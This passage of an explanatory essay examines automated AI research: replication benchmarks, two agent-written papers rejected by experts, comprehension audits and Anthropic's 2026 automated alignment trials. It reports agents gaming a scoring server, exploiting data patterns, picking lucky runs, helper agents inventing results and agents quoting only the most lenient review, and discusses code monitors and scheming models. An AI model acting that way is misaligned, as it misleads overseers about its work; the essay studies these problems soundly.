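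Outside experts can object to the grader, or argue that a higher score on short factual questions doesn't show that the model would be honest about its own goals. But they rarely read code line by line, so they could easily miss the leaked questions, and they won't notice a mistake that their whole field makes.

### Why the best of many results is too good

Lucky results become a bigger problem when agents can try hundreds of methods and report the best. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose agents test 150 training methods that are all equally good, with a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 150 scores will on average be 2.65 standard errors above the true value:

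expected best score = 0.50 + 2.65 × 0.03 ≈ 0.58

The winning method's score of 0.58 is about 0.08 too high, although nobody has cheated. The usual 95% confidence interval, from 0.52 to 0.64, doesn't include the true value.

Rerunning the winner's code with the same seed and questions would give 0.58 again. A fresh run, with a new seed and questions the agents have never used, would give 0.50 on average, because the luck that made this method the winner has no effect on the new errors. One fresh run still has a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily come out at 0.47 or 0.53.

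Rerunning an experiment with new seeds may not be enough. If half the variance in the errors comes from questions that happen to suit a particular method, a new run on the old questions would still give about 0.54. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the agents tested ten methods on it and reported only the best score, that score would again be too high, by about 0.05.

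Real methods differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is probably better than average. But if the true values vary as much as the errors do, its score will still be about 0.06 too high. Anthropic used held-out tests in its trials of automated researchers, where this kind of selection is hard to avoid.

### How well agents replicate published research

Agents have become very good at rerunning code. *CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent gets a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the output. A program then checks the answers against known results. At the hardest level, the agent has no instructions beyond the project's README file. At release, the benchmark's own agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level.

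A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed scores of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5 at the hardest level. By June 2026 the benchmark could no longer separate the best agents. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested 20 combinations of models, settings and agent software on a corrected set of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in one combination, and several other combinations reached 97.4%. The agent software made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% with the benchmark's own agent.

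Nadgir and colleagues corrected the benchmark because 15 of the original tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. In some tasks, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running anything. An agent in a laboratory could likewise claim to have replicated a result when it had only looked it up.

Five agents succeeded in 93% of repeated attempts but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it didn't help in deciding which replications to check again. Agents that repaired a specific fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program. A rewritten program also no longer tests whether the original code works.

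Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study comparing people working with and without an agent. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an agent in 25 of them. Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit. The agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions. The study measured speed and had no independent answers to check against, so it can't show whether the agent's reproductions were more or less accurate than those done without it.

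High scores on this benchmark don't show whether agents would notice research that doesn't hold up. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that *CORE-Bench* takes its papers from a collection biased towards projects that already reproduce. In some fields, more than half of results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. REPRO-Bench deliberately includes papers that don't reproduce and has agents rate each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. The 2026 paper reports that agents still perform poorly on this task.

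Rebuilding a method from its description is much harder than rerunning code. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 prominent machine learning papers from 2024 and had them write all the code themselves. The team then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine, so that graders could tell real output from numbers the agent had typed in.

Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break a full replication into small pass-or-fail requirements, weighted by importance, with 8,316 across all the papers. An AI judge graded each attempt against these requirements for about $66, while human experts took tens of hours. The judge had an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives) of 0.83 against human grading, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gave 0.49.

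The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 26.0% with different software and a longer time limit. On three of the papers, people with or pursuing a machine learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts per paper, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. These scores date from April 2025 and come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what agents can replicate today.

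An agent earns points for matching the published result, so if the paper is wrong, an agent that replicates the experiment carefully and reports its results honestly loses points. Better models won't fix this weakness in the scoring. A laboratory that trained replication agents on such a score would be teaching them to confirm whatever results they were given.

### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

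In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents using a design they call a shadow evaluation. They gave the agents only a research question, whereas replication benchmarks start with a finished paper. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

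One question, from alignment research, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate, when nobody yet knows the right answers. The agent could examine the model's internal workings and choose its own approach, but it had to show why the approach suited this kind of model in particular.

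Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, to six days, and ask for more readable drafts.

Both papers failed, and neither reviewer thought the decision was close. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper a 1.

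Africa objected mainly to the agent's choice of traits, measures and data, much of which seemed to him to have been decided after the fact. The agent had picked five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then mostly measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which is close to circular. He also couldn't see what the method was for, since by the paper's own account it did no better than an existing way of steering models.

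Nguyen objected to the agent's conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work well, because the agent had tried only a few and found that none did. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also offered a detector that did not use the model's internals, but he considered it a copy of earlier work. The detector's accuracy fell when the agent tested it on real changes in the data instead of artificial ones.

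Nguyen had worked on the same problem and noted that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. That experience let him confirm the narrow finding, which was probably right, but the broad claim was still unsupported. If other agents had relied on it, they might have abandoned a whole line of research after a few failed attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Some helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught all five. The agents also supplied code to reproduce their results, so both papers would probably have passed a rerun. The flaws were in the design and interpretation, and only people who knew the subject could judge how serious they were.

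The agents' logs show how the papers went wrong. The agents began with ideas that the experts found reasonable, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither started over when the work went badly, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions, including the conference's page limit.

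Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of Opus 4.8 that saw only the paper and a review form. This reviewer raised many of the experts' points, including the hand-picked traits, but it listed the serious faults among many minor ones. It never recommended acceptance, though its verdict was usually only a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

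The two agents also had access to outside AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. An agent that can choose which review to quote can make weak work look better than it is. Laboratories could avoid this by sending every review directly to the person judging the work.

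The reviews are detailed and the two rejections are convincing, but the study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his paper, a comment he said he would leave out of a formal review. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

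GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways on a repeat of the detector question. It did better at finding and working with a dataset that had changed in the real world, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test several.

Ordinary peer review would be a weaker check than these two experts. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers who have spent months on the same question can judge an answer much better, but a laboratory with thousands of AI-written papers will have very few such reviewers.

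### Signs that human review is thinning

People may also be looking less closely at the work they do review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared code changes made to 2,135 public AI repositories in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with changes made from October 2025 to June 2026. By the later period, the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code.

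The share of ordinary changes that another person reviewed stayed near 80%. Changes with detected AI use had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more contributors. By June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it.

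Much of that drop came from larger changes. The published figures imply that a reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while reviewers' comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. People may have been reading less carefully, but cleaner code or help from AI reviewers could also explain the decline in comments.

Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the June 2026 share was 44%, so much of the decline came from newer projects. The researchers selected these accounts by volume and did not establish that AI wrote their code.

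None of this measures review inside the leading laboratories, whose code is private. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. If the same is true of research, people who hand over their experiments to AI may become worse at checking them.

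### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research understand it. The test resembles the oral defence of a thesis and would work as follows:

1. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, learn how the laboratory works and follow its projects.
2. They select a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in output with few review comments.
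3. They study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.
4. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains the work. Members may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers.
5. The auditors grade the team on what it understood when it approved the work.

For each important aspect, at least one person has to be able to answer. The required depth depends on the subject:

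| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

A team can pass, pass conditionally with a deadline to fix a lesser gap, or fail. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution and the company pauses releases of anything that depends on it, including internal releases. Work resumes once auditors verify the fix. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release and force it to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

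In a fictional example, a team has built a system that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team's leader explains the design well and says the system leaves out runs that stop early. But the code gives those runs the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the meeting knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

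Auditors can detect that a laboratory is losing its understanding of its work without checking every contribution. If 25% of the contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. A failure shows the laboratory that it has a problem, but most of the contributions that nobody understands would still go unexamined.

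A more serious limit is that, under the rubric, errors of scientific judgement lead to recommendations rather than a failing result. In a second fictional example, an engineer sees a six-point swing in a benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. She can't justify leaving out the first, but the team still passes because its members know what they did. Choosing between two runs after seeing the results is the same practice as picking the best of 150 methods, on a smaller scale.

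The two papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected had flaws of this kind. A person who had read one of them carefully could explain exactly how the agent chose its traits or signals, and so pass the audit. Bodkin and colleagues do not count poor judgement as a failure because doing so would give teams more to hide. Their audits would make it harder to approve work that nobody has read, but a laboratory would still need someone to judge whether the conclusions are right.

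Teams in the lowest tier don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which addresses the objection that every team would fail because nobody fully understands modern AI systems. Another worry is that teams would cram for the audit. Giving them short notice helps, and auditors would look for documents written when the decision was made.

Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by accredited outsiders whom the laboratory can't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to embed outside evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Competition could also push companies to weaken the rules, and a voluntary scheme has little protection against that.

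The most basic objection is that AI systems could do the checking instead. Bodkin and colleagues reply that people should stay responsible until someone makes a strong safety case for removing them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a person who passes an audit would catch more errors than a good AI reviewer. No laboratory has tried the audits yet. A pilot could measure their cost and whether auditors agree, but finding no failures could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the audits miss problems.

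### Cost and independence

The available figures give a rough idea of how much more some checks cost than others:

| Check | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code | One agent working through 45 papers, 2025 | $73 in total |
| Rebuilding a method | One 12-hour attempt by o1, with AI grading | About $466 per paper |
| Expert review | The reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues | Days of an expert's time per paper |
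| Comprehension audit | Planned pilot of 22 audits | About 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit |

The dollar figures cover the use of AI models but not the computing power for the experiments. Repeating an experiment with new seeds usually costs about as much as running it the first time, which is trivial for a small test and prohibitive for a very large training run. Experts' time is the scarcest resource, so it makes sense to save it for results that other research or a safety assessment will depend on.

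Laboratories will be tempted to use the same model for the research and the replication. This matters little for a rerun or a repeat with new seeds, provided a script runs the code and records the result. The result then comes from running the code, and the new data are independent of the old regardless of which model starts the run.

A replicator that rebuilds an experiment from its description has to interpret that description. Two copies of a model may fill a gap in the same way, for example by writing the same lenient grader, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a laboratory's results are wrong and that a rebuild confirms 90% of the correct ones. If it also confirms 5% of the wrong ones, about 1.4% of confirmed results are wrong. If the replicator shares the original agent's tendencies and confirms 60% of the wrong ones, about 14% of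 confirmed results are wrong, which is not much better than the 20% with no check. A failed rebuild is still useful, because a different result from a copy of the same model probably points to something worth investigating.

Agents can also lose their independence by looking at the original work. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs because the agents had used sources from a forbidden list, which included the original authors' code. A replicator who knows the published number may also keep adjusting the experiment until it matches. Laboratories could avoid this by withholding the result, as in a shadow evaluation, and giving several agents the same question to see whether they reach the same answer.

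The evidence on judgements about design and interpretation is mixed. The copy of Opus 4.8 that reviewed the two rejected papers was more lenient than the experts but found many of the same faults, so a fresh reader can be useful even if it is the same model. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. Another company's model may not judge better, since GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it worked on the detector question. If different models tend to misjudge research in the same way, a laboratory could still need a person who knows the subject even if all the models agreed.

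## Anthropic's April 2026 trial on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, and a server reported the performance gap recovered (PGR) for every method they submitted. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score for the quality of their research, and experts rejected both agents' papers.

### Why Anthropic chose an oversight problem

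Earlier that year, Leike described the state of the field in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He was more optimistic than ever, mainly because Anthropic's models had become much better behaved during 2025. But he called this alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like optimising a test that developers can't see and don't fully trust. He considers alignment under those conditions the hard problem, and it remains unsolved.

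Leike's team spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He isn't sure why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods have little to add.

This seems to make alignment research difficult to automate, because it is itself a hard fuzzy task. Leike would start with the parts where researchers can already measure progress. He lists scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and unsupervised elicitation (getting a model to use what it knows without giving it labels), all of which he would measure with PGR. For production models, researchers can use automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the transcript. In other areas, he thinks researchers could write a scoring rubric, let agents optimise for it, and refine it until it is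 hard to cheat.

Leike also thinks automation can achieve a lot without good research taste. Decisions that need taste take up only a small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering would let the team do much more. But time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter, because someone can choose the wrong experiment in five minutes and waste a month of agents' work.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists weak-to-strong supervision among the open problems in scalable oversight, though Anthropic said it wasn't working on everything in the list. The hardest case it describes is one where the feedback contains a systematic error and the model is capable enough to exploit it, like a student who knows which wrong answers a less able teacher will mark as correct.

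Leike hoped that progress on weak-to-strong supervision would let agents take on fuzzier work later. Anthropic's announcement of the trial, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives an example. If agents found supervision methods that worked across many domains, the company could use those methods to train Claude to scope research projects, a skill that people can judge only imperfectly.

The team also had the simpler aim of saving researchers' time, which recalls Leike's 2022 argument about the shortage of researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem cannot go to the vaguer ones that need human judgement.

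### How the trial worked

Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated environment in which it could write code and train models. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. They had no set procedure, so each decided when to read, run a small test or start a full training run.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the two models differed clearly in ability, the weak one did better than chance, and every training run took less than two hours.

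They built three datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each had one test similar to the training data and another that was different or harder:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Training and similar test | Different or harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
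| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents developed their methods only on the chat data. Wen and colleagues kept the mathematics and code datasets to test whether the methods generalized, partly because agents had found ways to answer those questions without using the weak supervisor or the student's own knowledge.

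No sandbox contained the correct answers. An agent could send its student's predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time.

For a human baseline, two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data:

- training the student on all of the weak model's labels
- training it only on the labels the weak model was confident about
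- unsupervised elicitation
- training the student to write critiques that help the weak model judge

### The headline result

The best human-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing power.

A PGR of 0.97 means that imperfect labels worked almost as well as correct ones, not that the student was right 97% of the time. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the student would get 75% right if trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0.97 would then put the student at about 74.6%, so it would still get about a quarter of the questions wrong.

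The comparison with people is less informative than the two scores suggest. The authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had more time. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the 112 hours would cost $16,800, nearly as much as the agents did. The trial is good evidence that agents can make fast progress on this problem, but it doesn't show how far people would have got with the same freedom and 800 hours.

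The 0.97 was also the best of many scores, and the agents could see their test scores as they worked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. Luck probably inflated the winning score somewhat but is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

### What the starting directions contributed

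People gave each agent a different short, deliberately vague starting direction. For instance, they told one agent to use interpretability tools and another to think about giving some training examples more weight than others.

Wen and colleagues compared this team with nine agents that had no assigned directions. The second team made slower progress and finished with a lower PGR, at almost three times the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.7. Its agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions.

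To track this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each moment:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

p is the share of agents working in a given family, and the sum runs over all families. For nine agents, H is about 3.2 bits if each works in a different family, about 1 bit if five work in one family and four in another, and 0 if they all work in the same one. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the team with them.

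Only one team ran under each condition, and agents on a team read each other's findings, so this is a comparison of two runs. Chen and colleagues later gave five agents different human-written ideas to start from, on other alignment problems, and found no benefit. The two results may be compatible, because the ideas Chen and colleagues used were specific. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with them. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to one wasted time on it.

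Fixed procedures also hurt results. When agents had to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code and then run the full experiment, they rushed into compute-heavy runs before testing whether the idea made sense. Without a procedure, they usually ran a small experiment first. These observations come from small development runs that the team didn't repeat at full scale.

Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas may make up for a lack of research taste, because agents can try many cheap experiments and keep what works. That is plausible for this problem, but it depends on having a server that scores each method, so that agents can discard the bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also ran hundreds of experiments, but this didn't help them choose a good measure or recognise that their conclusions were too broad.

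People chose the problem and the measure, removed patterns from the data that would have given away the answers, threw out results obtained by cheating, and decided where else to test the methods. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, understated this work when he wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 454* (2026) that setting directions was the only meaningful role a person played in the research. The team without assigned directions still did well, so the directions may have been among the easier human contributions to replace.

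### One of the agents' methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They found most of them intuitive, though a few seemed alien. The simplest, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the weak model is most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments.

A method called EM Posterior scored 0.78 and is worth explaining because Anthropic later tried it on a production model. It treats each weak label as a report that could be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. On the chat data it works like this:

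1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. Do this with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak model's label is for each example. The clues include the weak model's confidence, whether the strong model agrees with it, and whether the strong model's preference changes with the wording. This step uses no correct labels. It looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels.
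3. Combine the strong model's opinion and the weak label into a probability that the first reply is better.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities. Use its new predictions to estimate the weak model's reliability again, recalculate the probabilities, and repeat once more.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. In an invented example, the strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that reply A is better. The weak model chooses B, and its labels on examples like this one are right 60% of the time. Then:

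odds that A is better = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.56 to 1

This is a probability of about 61%, so the method overrules the weak label and trains the student to lean towards A. If the weak model were right 90% of the time on such examples, the probability would drop to about 21% and the student would learn to prefer B.

Much of the information here comes from the strong model. Wen and colleagues allowed this because they were interested in any way of drawing out a strong model's abilities and considered a wider range of methods than Burns and colleagues had. A high PGR therefore partly measures the strong model's existing knowledge.

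### Where the methods stopped working

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' best methods to the mathematics and code datasets. They could adjust settings for the new data but couldn't add or remove parts of a method. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. If the researchers chose the settings by looking at test scores, these figures are a little high too, but they are much better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed the method on a different kind of question.

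The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. In this trial, the researchers could find the cause because they had correct answers for all three datasets.

In the last test, the team used EM Posterior and Anthropic's own training systems to train a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge which chat replies were more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM Posterior, which several others had beaten or come close to on the chat data. Nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

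Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a strong model that gave A a 51% chance instead of 70% would hardly ever overrule a weak label. They suspect the preferences were weak because they had the model answer with only a single letter. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they didn't try that.

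One failed attempt with one method isn't strong evidence that the approach can't work on large models. But it fits the researchers' observation elsewhere that agents tend to find tricks suited to their particular models and data. Methods that failed on the small models might also work on larger ones. Directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed in the trial, probably because the small models weren't capable enough. An agent searching directly on a large model might therefore find different and better methods, though each experiment would cost much more.

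### Scoring without doing the research

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving weak-to-strong supervision. Some exploited patterns in the data, some picked lucky training runs, and some used the scoring server's replies to work out test answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods. When they changed the environment to block one, agents found others.

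Several safeguards were weaker than they might seem:

- Keeping the correct answers out of the sandboxes prevented agents from reading them, but the server's scores still revealed some.
- A limit on submissions only worked when it was extremely strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, agents budgeted their attempts and cheated in the same ways.
- The different or harder tests didn't expose methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data, because the patterns were in those tests too.

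Human inspection worked better. Anthropic reports that its researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. They also chose the chat dataset for the main experiment because it was the hardest of the three to exploit, and they tested the methods on data the agents hadn't used. Wen and colleagues recommend that others also test on entirely new datasets.

These checks make it unlikely that the main result is an artefact. But people can only disqualify the hacks they recognise, and the researchers had not anticipated all of the ones they found. In this trial, people could understand the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

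### From PGR to superhuman systems

Anthropic doesn't claim that the trial makes Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist. Its hope for automated research rests on a longer argument:

1. Agents find methods that raise PGR on questions with known answers.
2. Some of those methods work across many domains.
3. Developers use them to train AI systems on fuzzy tasks, where people can give only weak supervision.
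4. Those systems then do alignment research that no script can score.

The trial strongly supports the first step, at least for one pair of small models. The evidence for the second is mixed. One method worked on all three datasets, but another failed on code, and there was no clear gain in production. Nobody has tested the last two steps.

One reader of Leike's post objected to measuring progress on oversight with PGR at all, writing that researchers can calculate it but that it doesn't capture the hard thing they are trying to study. Leike's account of the hard problem supports this objection. He described developers optimising a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust, whereas the agents in the trial had a test based on answers that people trusted.

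Those answers also had more influence than the phrase "weak supervision" suggests. The student never trained on them, but the agents used scores calculated from them to decide which methods to keep. Nobody could select methods this way on a task without known answers.

The result on code shows the risk of carrying a method over to a task without known correct answers. The second method did well on chat and mathematics but made the code model worse. A developer who had only that method, and no correct answers for code, could not have measured the harm. Someone who understood the method might have guessed that it depended on the strong model's untrained ability, but would still have had to judge whether that ability was good enough for code.

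Human supervisors are also likely to make different mistakes from those of a small model. A larger model can correct many of a small model's errors, but people may share blind spots with the AI systems they supervise. EM Posterior would make such shared errors worse. In the earlier example, if the weak label also favours A and the method estimates that it is 80% reliable, the probability that A is better rises from 70% to about 90%. If both models favour A because of the same mistake, the student is trained on a wrong answer that the method rates as very likely to be right.

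The method also assumes that the strong model's opinions are sincere. That was reasonable for a small base model with no apparent reason to mislead, but much less safe for a model that might be scheming, because it could give misleading opinions on the questions that mattered.

Leike's best reply is his argument for an alignment MVP. Developers would only have to supervise an AI researcher about as good as they are, and he expects them to understand its work because alignment is their own field. The gap in ability between supervisor and student would then be small, and methods like these might only have to correct modest errors. The trial gives this some support, since the researchers could follow what the agents had done. But they already had a trustworthy score for each method, so they didn't have to judge from an explanation alone whether a method worked.

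Bowkis and colleagues use the trial as an example of the early stage of automation, when people still judge what a better score means. Here, people have to judge whether PGR on two small models is informative about overseeing much stronger ones, and the agents did not help answer that question.

Anthropic's researchers don't seem to think PGR settles the question either. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the April trial, still class scalable oversight as a hard-to-supervise task and contrast it with problems with public benchmarks.

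A more direct test of the argument would use people as the weak supervisors. Non-experts could label research proposals as promising or not, and agents would choose a training method without seeing any scores for that task. Experts would then grade the trained model's judgements. This would still miss mistakes the experts share, but it would test whether a method found by optimising PGR helps with the kind of judgement Anthropic ultimately wants to automate.

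## Anthropic's August 2026 trial on measurable alignment failures

Anthropic's next trial of automated researchers targeted faults familiar to many chatbot users, such as flattery and invented facts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents retrain small language models to reduce ten failures, one at a time. Public benchmarks exist for these failures, so the agents could check whether each attempt had worked. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had described an earlier agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks in a similar way.

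### How the agents worked

A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each team member then read the survey and its teammates' results, proposed a training method, wrote a program to carry it out, and submitted the trained model for scoring. The agents repeated this until scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

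In one proposal for reducing sycophancy, the target model answers a question and then receives an objection, such as "Are you sure?" The model writes two replies, one that stands by its answer and one that gives in, and training makes the first more likely.

The target models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a model with plenty of room to improve. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

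### The scoring rule

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise. On each one, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

In an invented example with three benchmarks, a method does well on two and hardly moves the third:

| Benchmark | Untrained score | Trained score | Share closed |
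|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.1 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares:

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

An ordinary average would be 0.57. If benchmark C had stayed at 0.60, the overall score would have been zero regardless of the other two results. An agent therefore can't score well by perfecting only the easiest benchmark.

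A method must also pass a capability check on three tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. It fails if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lies entirely below the untrained model's. Suppose the untrained model follows all the instructions in 60% of 200 prompts, which gives an interval of about 53% to 67%. A trained model that scores 45% has an interval of about 38% to 52% and fails. One that scores 50% passes because its interval extends to about 57% and overlaps the untrained model's, although it may well have become worse at following instructions.

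### The safeguards

**Method papers.** Before training, an agent writes a short paper explaining the method and why it should work. The system locks the paper before any result comes in, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit the score. The papers also let people understand a method without rerunning it.

A copy of Opus 4.8 monitors the code by reading each program before it runs. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that trains on answers from the research agent or a larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could improve a small model by writing good answers for it to copy, which would not help a developer whose most capable model had the fault. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the paper leaves out an important detail. Any later change to the code needs new approval.

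**Isolated held-out data.** The data for one more benchmark are stored under a separate user account that the agents can't read. Agents know which benchmarks they are optimising but not which one is held out. They receive a score for each benchmark they are optimising and an overall score, but never see the test questions. The held-out benchmark tests the same kind of failure in a different setting, to catch methods that fit only a benchmark's format. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading, the held-out test has the model use software tools. The held-out test for power-seeking is less independent, because it uses unseen games from a benchmark that the agents had optimised.

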